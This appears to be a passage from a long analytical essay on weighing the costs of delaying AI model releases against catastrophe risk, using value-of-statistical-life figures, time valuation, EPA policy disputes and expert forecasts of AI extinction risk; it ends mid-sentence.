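Waymo's safety record has gaps. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and they have driven in hardly any snow. They also haven't driven far enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

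Still, the data weaken RAND's assumption about learning. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 0.01 per cent of the miles Americans drive in a year. Yet a small fleet on restricted roads was evidently enough to produce a car far more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers, though not one that can drive everywhere. This favours a staged release, which allows most of the learning with a small part of the risk. Kalra thought the right policy was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting for near perfection, because public anger over an early crash could halt the industry.

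In March 2026 Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By the B × d formula, suspending the taxis for six months would allow about 23 such crashes, and more if the suspension also set back the fleet's growth.

None of this transfers easily to a system that could fail everywhere at once. A car crash usually kills a few people at most, and the maker can study it and correct the fault. Deaths rise roughly in line with the number of cars, so even dangerous cars did little damage in the early years of the example. A widely used AI model runs as many copies with the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a weakness may be able to exploit it in every copy within the same week. A catastrophe might also leave no one able to correct the fault.

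Even a very small chance of such a failure can outweigh the benefits of early release. In RAND's 20-year delay scenario, waiting led to 520,000 more deaths. If releasing the cars early had carried a 1-in-16,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth, and waiting would have removed that chance, the expected deaths from releasing early and from waiting would have been about equal. No fleet could drive enough miles to rule out a chance that small.

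### Inventions that nobody has seen

Joshua Levine's 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, is about losses that, unlike road deaths, leave no record. Levine argues that in the short run, a rule costs whatever it takes to administer plus the output that firms give up. In the long run, the loss also includes products that never appear because the rule discouraged someone from trying. His possible examples include a life-saving treatment, an early warning of a natural disaster and a new profession. He thinks it would be especially damaging to require approval whenever a developer alters a model or uses it for a new task, because so much progress comes from experiment.

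Officials will tend to give too little weight to patients who die because nobody invented the drug they needed. People harmed by an AI system can complain or sue, but these patients don't know what went wrong.

But Levine doesn't count any of the missing inventions. He cites forecasts that AI will raise world output by 2 to 10 per cent, which he considers very optimistic, and he doesn't estimate how much of that gain any particular law would prevent. His other evidence is that the seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and he blames European regulation for much of the gap. But Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language. And a firm's value is a poor measure of what the public gains from its products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that innovators captured only about 3 per cent of the social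 returns from major technologies, so Europeans may get much of the benefit of American inventions without owning the companies.

A rule may prevent accidents that nobody will ever hear about, so an analyst who includes unseen inventions at full value ought to include those accidents too. Levine also treats the inventions as lost, when many would only be late or would appear somewhere else first.

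An analyst can roughly estimate the benefit of at least some inventions that haven't been made yet. Suppose that 40 drug projects are waiting for a new model, that each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and that a successful drug saves 500 lives a year. The expected benefit is 2,000 lives a year. Delaying the model by six months delays the drugs by less than that, because laboratory work and clinical trials take up most of the time and some of that work can go ahead with older models. If the drugs arrive two months late, about 330 fewer lives are saved, about ten years from now. If the model mainly sped up the trials themselves, the drugs could be the full six months late, and 1,000 fewer lives would be saved. Any of these inputs could be badly wrong, but critics can at least dispute each one separately.

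## Putting money values on lives and time

An analyst can estimate how many patients would die during a delay and the dollar value of the services that users would lose. To add the two together, the analyst needs a dollar value for a small change in someone's chance of dying.

Economists usually quote that price as the value of a statistical life, or VSL, which is what many people together would pay for small reductions in risk that prevent one death on average. For each person, it is a rate of exchange between money and risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to be rid of a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, the rate is

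VSL = willingness to pay / reduction in the chance of dying = $1,000 / (1/10,000) = $10 million

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. To avoid this confusion, it has proposed quoting the price of a "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk.

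Agencies used much lower figures until about 1980. Their "cost of death" was mainly the victim's lost earnings and came to a few hundred thousand dollars, the economist W. Kip Viscusi told Merrefield in *Q&A*. Early in the Reagan administration, the White House budget office rejected a rule on hazardous chemicals in workplaces because its costs exceeded its benefits. Viscusi redid the analysis with a VSL of $3 million to $4 million, which made the benefits about ten times as large. The White House approved the rule the day after it received his analysis.

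### Wages, surveys and the official figures

The best-known evidence comes from wages. Economists compare the pay of workers whose jobs have different death rates, after adjusting for education, experience and other things that affect pay. If a job pays $520 a year more than a similar one but carries an extra 1 in 25,000 annual chance of death, the VSL is $13 million, the figure Viscusi would choose today. Economists have made similar comparisons using the prices of safer cars and of houses near hazardous waste sites, and they also ask people directly in surveys.

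All of these methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi warns that wage studies using older data on workplace deaths may overstate the VSL by 70 to 80 per cent because of selective publication of results. He would rely instead on studies that use the official census of fatal work injuries. He also thinks selective publication is rampant in survey research.

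But we can learn little from wages about how people regard a slow death from disease. In a survey for EPA, Viscusi asked how many traffic deaths would be as bad as a given number of deaths from bladder cancer, and found that respondents judged a cancer death about 20 per cent worse than a traffic death. Nobody earns extra pay for living with the risk of an AI-designed pandemic, so an analyst of AI has to use a value estimated from wages on building sites and in factories, or ask people about a danger they have never experienced.

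The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. EPA's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $12 million at 2025 prices. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its VSL guidance, citing objections to doubling the value for children (Federal Register 2026).

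The top of the HHS range is a little over three times the bottom. That is a large spread for an ordinary rule, but an analyst of AI faces larger uncertainties. In the first section's example of an AI system that might kill a million people, the two candidate probabilities differed by a factor of 100.

### Counting years instead of deaths

Some analysts count the years of life that people lose. HHS derives the value of a year by dividing the VSL by the remaining years of a typical 40-year-old, discounted to the present:

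value of a life-year = VSL / discounted remaining years = $14.1 million / 23.1 = about $611,000

A 40-year-old can expect to live 40.7 more years. Discounting reduces this to 23.1 years at a rate of 3 per cent and 13.7 at 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, each discounted year is worth $1.03 million. The higher rate gives a higher value per year only because the same $14.1 million is divided by fewer discounted years.

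Counting years of life lost instead of deaths could change whether an AI delay looks worthwhile, because the people who would die waiting for better medicine are often old or ill, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Suppose a delay leads to the deaths of 1,000 patients who would each have lived five more years, and prevents 1,000 expected deaths among people who are about 40 on average. If an analyst counts deaths, each group's loss is valued at $14.1 billion, and the two cancel out. Counting years reduces the value of the patients' loss to $2.8 billion, which makes the delay look very good.

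Viscusi would use life-years only for very short extensions of life. In his research, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with age, peaks in middle age and then falls, so a year of life doesn't have a constant value. He also thinks using one VSL for everyone is fairer. Most agencies do this, but when the result depends on whether the analysis values lives or life-years, as it does here, readers should see both results.

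### Why the rate fails for large risks

People who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk would have to pay $10 million to avoid certain death at the same rate, and hardly anyone has $10 million. The VSL describes trades in small risks. An invented person shows how far it stretches. Suppose this person has wealth W of $2 million, has no use for money after death, and values being alive in proportion to the fifth root of their wealth. To remove a chance p of dying, the most they would pay is

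x = W × [1 − (1 − p)⁵]

and the least they would accept for taking on the same risk is

y = W × [1/(1 − p)⁵ − 1]

| Chance of death | VSL × chance | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $98,000 | $103,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1m | $0.82m | $1.39m |
| 1 in 2 | $5m | $1.94m | $62m |
| Certain | $10m | $2m | No sum is enough |

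Multiplying the risk by the VSL works well for this person up to a risk of about 1 in 100, and EPA says its rules reduce yearly risks by at most about 1 in 1,000. Above about 1 in 100, the VSL overstates what people could pay to avoid the risk and understates what they would demand to accept it. The amount they would demand matters more for AI, because most of the people at risk are bystanders.

The same caution applies to whole populations. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year. Multiplying that total by a very small chance of everyone dying is easier to defend, because each person's risk is small. However, the result includes only the value people place on their own survival.

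### What an hour is worth

Most users of an AI system will gain much less from it than a longer life, such as a few minutes saved on a tedious task. Kearsley values an hour of unpaid time at $20.27, the median American wage after tax, because that is roughly what people give up when they choose leisure over another hour of work. For time at work, HHS doubles the pre-tax wage to cover benefits and overheads, so an hour of a lawyer's time costs about $149.

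Much of the evidence on the value of unpaid time comes from travel. A driver who pays a $6 toll to save 20 minutes values an hour at $18 or more, and one who takes the slower free road values it at less than $18. Researchers who study these choices usually find that people value travel time below their wage. Transport analysts have therefore often valued an hour at about half of hourly income for local personal trips and a larger fraction for long ones. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the current federal values as $21.80 an hour for local trips and $28.20 for trips between cities.

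Federal guidance values time spent waiting at twice the usual rate. The value of saving an hour evidently depends on how unpleasant that hour would have been. An AI agent that waits on hold with an insurance company saves its user time worth more than $20 an hour, but the time saved by one that plans a holiday may be worth nothing to a user who enjoys planning holidays.

### Two minutes a day for a billion people

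Suppose a new AI model would save a billion people two minutes a day compared with the model they already use. Over a 90-day delay, they would lose 3 billion hours, worth $61 billion at the HHS value of time. That is also the value of preventing about 4,300 deaths at $14.1 million each.

For one person, trading two minutes a day against a small risk of death is ordinary, though weighing thousands of deaths against those minutes sounds monstrous. Each user loses three hours, worth $61, and someone with a VSL of $14.1 million would accept a risk of death of about 4 in a million for that sum. Driving 350 miles carries roughly the same risk, and people often do it for less. The total depends on the $61 figure, however, which is doubtful for several reasons. First, it is based on an American wage of $20.27 an hour, and most of the billion users earn much less.

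Another doubt is whether two minutes are worth anything. Transport economists have argued about this for decades, because new roads often save each driver very little time. Some argue for ignoring small savings because nobody can do much with an extra minute. The usual reply is that small savings sometimes add up to a useful one. If buses leave every ten minutes, a passenger who reaches the stop a minute earlier usually waits a minute longer, but one in ten catches an earlier bus and gains ten minutes, so the average gain is still one minute. Ignoring small savings would also make the answer depend on how an analyst divides up a project, since ten model releases that each save a minute would be worth nothing even though a single release that saves ten minutes would be worth a lot.

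The reply is convincing for a commute, which ends at a definite time. It is weaker for AI if the two minutes come as twenty scattered six-second gaps, each too short for anyone to start something else. An analyst can test this by checking whether users finish work earlier or get more done.

The value of saved time also depends on how people use it. If an office worker uses the saved minutes to write twice as many emails, colleagues have to spend time reading them. Users also have to spend time checking the AI's work. An analyst should subtract both amounts of time from the savings. The analyst should also not add time savings to the survey values in the previous section, since saving time is one reason people would want so much in return for giving up AI.

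The value of time is even easier to misjudge when AI takes over work completely. Suppose a firm uses AI to replace 1,000 hours of work by an employee who earned $24 an hour. The firm saves $24,000 in wages, but the employee loses the same amount, so the saving is not itself a gain to society. The gain is the value of what the employee does with those hours. If another firm hires them immediately at the same wage, the gain is about $24,000 of extra output. If they stay at home and value their free time at $8 an hour, it is $8,000, minus any harm to their health or skills. Valuing every displaced hour at the full wage assumes that everyone immediately finds an equally good job.

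### Objections to pricing lives

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that life and health have no meaningful price, and that using a dollar figure makes a moral choice look like a technical one. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, replies in *Valuing Life* (2014) and elsewhere that agencies put a price on small risks, which people trade for money all the time. Regulators who refuse to name a price still make the trade-off. If a regulator requires a $5 million measure that prevents one death but rejects a $50 million measure that would prevent another, it has implicitly valued preventing a death at between $5 million and $50 million.

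American air pollution law gives both sides some support. It shows that a government can protect people without pricing their lives, but one of its rules allowed no trade-offs and produced very little protection. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress largely avoided weighing costs against health in the Clean Air Act. For hazardous pollutants such as carcinogens, the 1970 law required an "ample margin of safety". The only safe level for many of them seemed to be zero, and by 1990 EPA had issued just eight standards. Congress then told the agency to base its limits on the best control technology in use.

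John Broome, an economist and philosopher, made a different objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). If a project is certain to kill one of 10,000 people, each may accept $1,000 for the risk. But if the government knew who would die, that person would refuse any sum, and the project would fail the compensation test. Broome asks why not knowing the victim's name should make the death acceptable. Defenders reply that governments must decide with what they know, and that people who take a 1 in 10,000 risk for good pay aren't making a mistake just because one of them will be unlucky. The objection is strongest when someone is sure to die. With a small chance of an AI catastrophe, probably nobody will die, but if the catastrophe happens, every victim could make Broome's complaint.

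Consent is a more serious difficulty for AI. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to the risk, but a person killed by a cyberattack on a hospital has not. Defenders of the VSL can answer that the roofer's wage is only evidence of how bad the risk is, and that the law must still decide who may impose it on whom. That seems right, but it means passing a benefit-cost test doesn't give a company permission to impose the risk. It also strengthens the case for using the compensation bystanders would accept for bearing the risk, although Viscusi opposes this unless an agency can show that the figures are valid. He notes that they often exceed willingness to pay by more than economists can reconcile with rational behaviour.

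Poorer people are willing to pay less for safety because they have less money. Viscusi reports that the average VSL is 1.9 times the value for American workers at the 10th percentile of income. If the average is HHS's figure of $14.1 million, such a worker's own VSL would be about $7.4 million. Viscusi defends using one average for everyone because it avoids treating that worker's death as a smaller loss. But a single average can hurt poorer people when they have to pay for their own protection. A safety feature that costs $1,000 and removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would pass a benefit-cost test at $14.1 million, but this worker would pay only $740 for it. Sunstein has argued that agencies should use the lower figure in such cases. His argument doesn't apply when somebody else pays, as an AI company might. The differences are far larger between countries, which raises the question of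 income weights.

Benefit-cost totals tend to omit goods without a price, such as people's control over decisions about their own lives, their privacy and the satisfaction of doing skilled work. Break-even analysis can show how much these goods would have to be worth to change the result. If releasing a system would weaken every American's privacy but otherwise bring net benefits of $3.4 billion, the costs exceed the benefits when the lost privacy is worth more than $10 per person on average. This method doesn't work for people who say they wouldn't give up their privacy for any amount of money, so an analysis should report their objection in words.

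### What happened when EPA stopped pricing health

EPA's January 2026 economic analysis of new emission limits for gas turbines gives companies' costs and savings in dollars but describes the health effects of fine particles and ozone only in words (EPA 2026). The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" and that it would not put a dollar value on these effects again until it trusted the modelling.

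EPA's argument had some merit, because the agency had sometimes multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. According to newspaper text kept by the Archive of Political Emails, Susan Dudley accepted that the agency's past statements had implied false precision, but she opposed fixing this by no longer quantifying the health effects.

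The turbine figures show the problem with that remedy. At a 3 per cent discount rate, EPA estimated that the rule would save companies $34 million if they built two turbines of an efficient type and $87 million if they built four. The rule allows this type to emit more nitrogen oxides, which help to form fine particles and ozone. Between 2027 and 2032, total emissions fall by 765 tons with two turbines and rise by 220 tons with four. The four-turbine case looks $53 million better because EPA put a money value on the fuel but not on the emissions. EPA also counted 30 years of fuel savings for each turbine, but its emissions figures stop in 2032.

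*EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that a 2024 analysis valued the health benefits of tightening the turbine limits at $27 million to $92 million a year. Those figures are for a different version of the rule, but they suggest that the omitted effects were large enough to matter.

Viscusi called the decision "irresponsible" and pointed out that even before 1980, agencies never valued lives at zero. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) published a detailed rebuttal, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, with Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. They explain that EPA had reported ranges and tested alternative assumptions for decades, and had even asked experts for probabilities. They add that costs are uncertain too, partly because companies find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect.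 The turbine analysis covers uncertainty about costs in about six lines and still estimates them in dollars.

An EPA spokeswoman told NPR, in a story carried by GBH, that the agency still considers health. But Caroline Cecot, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that refusing to put a dollar value on large benefits while still counting costs in dollars is not neutral, because it predictably makes regulation look less justified.

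Viscusi expects the courts to overturn the new approach, but that is less certain than he suggests. Arnold & Porter note that courts don't enforce the executive orders behind these analyses, and that the turbine limits are legally based on available technology. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused EPA's request to scrap a 2024 standard for fine particles (Daly 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). EPA had complained to the court that its previous leaders ignored the costs to business.

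That standard shows how little precision a decision may need. *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* (Robinson) gives EPA's central estimates for 2032 as about $590 million in costs and over $22 billion in benefits, including at least 2,000 deaths avoided. If each death avoided is valued at $14.1 million, preventing 42 deaths would cover the cost. EPA's estimate of deaths avoided could therefore be more than 40 times too high and the standard would still be worthwhile.

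Many studies have linked fine particles to deaths, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so EPA's concern about false precision applies much more strongly to AI. One confident figure for the expected harm would mislead readers, but giving no figure would mislead them more. Suppose a delay costs $10 billion in lost use and avoids expected harm worth between $1 billion and $100 billion. Under EPA's new practice, the analysis would show a $10 billion loss and describe the possible dangers only in words. A government that wanted the delay could bias the analysis the other way, by pricing the danger and describing the lost medical progress only in words.

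An analysis should give ranges for both the cost of a delay and the harm it would prevent, apply the same standard of evidence to each, and state how much harm the delay must prevent to justify its cost. If preventing a death is valued at $14.1 million, the benefits of a $10 billion delay equal its costs when it prevents about 710 expected deaths.

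## Estimating how much risk a delay must remove to pay for itself

To compare a delay's break-even point with estimates of AI risk, an analyst has to express it as a reduction in the chance of catastrophe instead of a number of deaths:

required reduction in risk = C / (N × f × V)

Here C is the cost of the delay, N is the number of people included in the analysis, f is the share of them the catastrophe would kill, and V is the value of a statistical life (VSL).

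### A 90-day delay

Suppose a company is ready to release a frontier model but waits 90 days, which costs Americans $100 billion in lost benefits. The analysis also assumes a population of 340 million current US residents, a value of $10 million per expected death avoided, and no discounting. The $100 billion cost is probably too high for a single model, since the productivity forecasts quoted earlier imply that delaying the whole technology by three months would cost roughly $50 billion to $110 billion.

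If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the loss is $3,400 trillion, and the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 34,000, or 0.003 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 1 per cent of people, the delay must lower the chance by 1 in 340, or 0.3 percentage points, to break even. In both cases, a delay that breaks even prevents 10,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on American roads in 90 days.

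| Cost of the delay | Catastrophe kills everyone | Kills 10% | Kills 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| $100bn (base case) | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 340 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 34 |

If a delay costs ten times as much, it must remove ten times as much risk. In the bottom right corner, the delay has to remove almost 3 percentage points of risk. If the total risk is 2 per cent, that delay would cost more than it is worth even if it removed all of it.

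Critics of such calculations say the probabilities are made up. Break-even analysis only partly answers this objection, because someone still has to judge whether the required reduction is plausible, and few people have an intuition for a number as small as 1 in 34,000. Most would probably agree that 90 days of extra testing might reduce the chance of extinction by that much, but they would find it just as hard to rule out that the delay *raises* the chance by the same amount, for instance by letting a careless rival catch up. The analysis is only useful with some evidence about whether the delay raises or lowers the risk, and roughly by how much.

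### Surveys and forecasting panels

The most quoted probabilities come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Each participant received one of three questions. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second added a limit of 100 years, and the third covered only such outcomes caused by humans failing to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5 per cent for the first two and 10 per cent for the third, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction.

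The middle 90 per cent of answers to the first question ran from 0 to 70 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. An analyst can't put any of these figures straight into the break-even formula, because disempowered people may still be alive.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives another example of how much wording affects survey forecasts. The median date moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the automation of all labour instead of machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical human. Surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve.

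Forecasting tournaments give people more time to think and to argue with each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. Hadshar reports that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among experts on the subject and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. In another of the institute's exercises, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Even the sceptics' figure is about 40 times the reduction in risk that the 90-day delay needs to pay for itself if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

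AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. The experts' better forecast is apparently little reason to trust their higher estimates of extinction risk. As the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

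The newest panel results, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked for forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. Panelists were asked to forecast this separately for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

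| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking AI systems instead of people adds little evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first of the 2023 survey questions. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk doesn't regard the answers as independent judgments, and an analyst shouldn't count them as 241 more expert opinions.

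### Fault trees and incident records

Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by breaking it into smaller failures. In a fault tree, they start with the accident and work backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They estimate the probability of each failure and combine these probabilities. An event tree starts with a first failure and works forward through what might follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975.

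*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a discussion among twenty-two experts about whether such methods can work for AI. A basic difficulty is that a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has thought of, whereas reactor designers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Another is that most current models treat the steps as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

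Assuming that the steps of an attack are independent can make a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose an attack needs four steps and an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose the system is equally likely to be strong, with a 19 per cent chance at every step, or weak, with a 1 per cent chance. Its average chance at each step is still 10 per cent, but the attack now succeeds about 1 time in 1,500.

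The data for these models are also poor. Benchmarks measure whether an AI system can do something, not how often someone will use it to cause harm. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom show how much AI contributed. As more attackers use AI, it gets harder to tell what they could have done without it. Jackson and colleagues consider expert judgment a workable substitute, but experts need some data for their estimates, and few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons.

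A clean record would also be weak evidence of safety, because an analyst would need about 100,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to rule out a risk of 1 in 34,000 per release with 95 per cent confidence. Insurers can check their flood models against actual floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way until the catastrophes it was meant to help prevent have happened.

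Many of the resulting estimates are best read as lower bounds, because they cover only the modelled scenarios. A delay passes the break-even test if it is estimated to remove more risk than required in those scenarios alone and doesn't add risk elsewhere. If the estimate is lower than required, the test is inconclusive.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that models can give different estimates of the size of a risk and still rank the remedies in the same order. That ranking is enough to choose between a delay and better security that cost the same, but not to decide whether either is worth $100 billion.

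### The change in risk

Nearly all of these figures describe how likely a catastrophe is. The benefit of a delay depends on how much *less* likely the delay makes it, and the two can be very different. Suppose one AI system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and 90 days of work would lower this to 9.999 per cent. Another has a 0.1 per cent chance, which the same work would halve. The first system is a hundred times as dangerous, but delaying it removes a risk of only 1 in 100,000 and fails the test. Delaying the second removes 1 in 2,000 and passes easily. (Of course, nobody should release the first system after the 90 days either.)

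Forecasts of the risk from all AI must also be divided among models before they can be applied to one. The panel's median expert gave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid. If companies release 50 frontier models in that time and each contributes equally, each release carries a risk of 1 in 5,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the 90-day delay has to remove about 15 per cent of the model's risk. If it would kill a tenth of the population, the delay has to reduce the risk by 1 in 3,400, which is more than the model's entire risk.

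How much risk a delay removes depends on what people do with the time. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a flaw that would lead to extinction. Ninety days of testing would find the flaw 20 per cent of the time, and the company would then fix it half the time. The delay would remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, more than three times the reduction required for it to pay for itself. If testing would find the flaw only 2 per cent of the time, the delay would remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is too little. Nobody knows the detection rate for flaws like this, and it affects the result as much as the probability that the flaw exists, which people usually argue about.

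The evidence on changes in risk is much thinner than the evidence on levels. Among the forecasts, the closest to an estimate of such a change is the gap between the panel's slow and rapid scenarios, which is 8 percentage points by 2100. But the scenarios differ by far more than a 90-day delay, and AI might progress slowly for reasons unrelated to policy. The panel's cybercrime forecasts have the same weakness, though they are at least in dollars. The median expert expects Americans to report losses of $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Even if a 90-day delay saved a quarter of that $24 billion difference, the required cut in extinction risk would fall only from 1 in 34,000 to about 1 in 36,000.

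In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about the effect of policy. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with existing practices and with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. They estimated that these efforts would lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by about 10 percentage points, to 12 per cent, and from misaligned AI by 8 points, to 9 per cent.

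It is misleading to compare this 10-point cut with the far smaller cut, thousands of times less, that the 90-day delay needs if everyone would die, because Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. A 10-point cut in the chance of losing $100 billion is worth only $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues also left the policies undefined, so each expert may have imagined a different package, and they didn't ask any of the experts about a delay. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as verified frequencies.

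Better evidence is possible for some dangers. Developers already run experiments to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers with a task. A company could run such an experiment on the same model before and after spending 90 days improving its safeguards. This would directly measure the change in how much the model helps, though only for the kinds of attack tested.

A delay can have some value even if nobody fixes anything, because people live longer before the danger arrives. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the method described earlier converts a VSL of $10 million into about $430,000 per year of life. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, postponing the danger by 90 days is worth about $360 billion to the American population, well above the cost of the delay. But this estimate assumes that the whole danger is postponed by 90 days. If one company waits and its rivals don't, most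 of the danger still arrives on the original date.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary benefit-cost analysis to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85 per cent in the next one, and an American's chance of dying in such a disaster in that decade is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

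They then estimate that a package of measures would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list come to about $320 billion, most of it for vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion.

They assume that the package lowers the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this for ten years at 7 per cent, the highest rate agencies had to use, leaves $646 billion, so the package comfortably passes a benefit-cost test even with inputs chosen to make passing hard.

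The estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is still a guess, but it can be fairly rough, because with their other inputs the package would break even if it reduced risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the risk they start with. Since AI accounts for only about 3 per cent of the listed spending, the result is weak evidence about whether AI measures pay for themselves, and even weaker evidence about whether delays do.

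Shulman and Thornley make their case without relying on the value of future generations, for two reasons. Many people don't accept that it would be an enormous moral loss if those generations never existed. And anyone who does accept it can justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, but voters would not tolerate such sacrifices. They calculate that about 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to those people alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

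A common objection is that there are far cheaper ways to save lives. The package costs about $2.2 million for each expected American life saved. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025; an OOM is a factor of ten) notes that the best charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. Health economists also use stricter thresholds than the VSL. Shulman and Thornley find that at $100,000 per healthy year of life, the package's benefit is $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, a figure often cited in American medicine, the benefit would be about half that, and the package as a whole would cost more than it was worth.

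Impatient_Longtermist agrees with the commenter about charities but thinks that such analyses are meant for governments, which already use the VSL to decide how to protect their own citizens. That explains why the analysis uses the VSL, but it doesn't show that the money does the most good. The objection is weaker against a delay than against spending, because the $100 billion cost of the 90-day delay is mostly benefits that users would have received, so cancelling the delay wouldn't give charities $100 billion. An analyst could still apply a stricter test by valuing each life at the charities' price of $5,000. If all 8.2 billion people in the world are counted, the delay would then have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 410 to pay for itself.

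### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a much larger figure for AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 per cent of the people it infected. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount.

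His model takes the development of AI as given, unlike his earlier paper on how much risk faster growth could justify. The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

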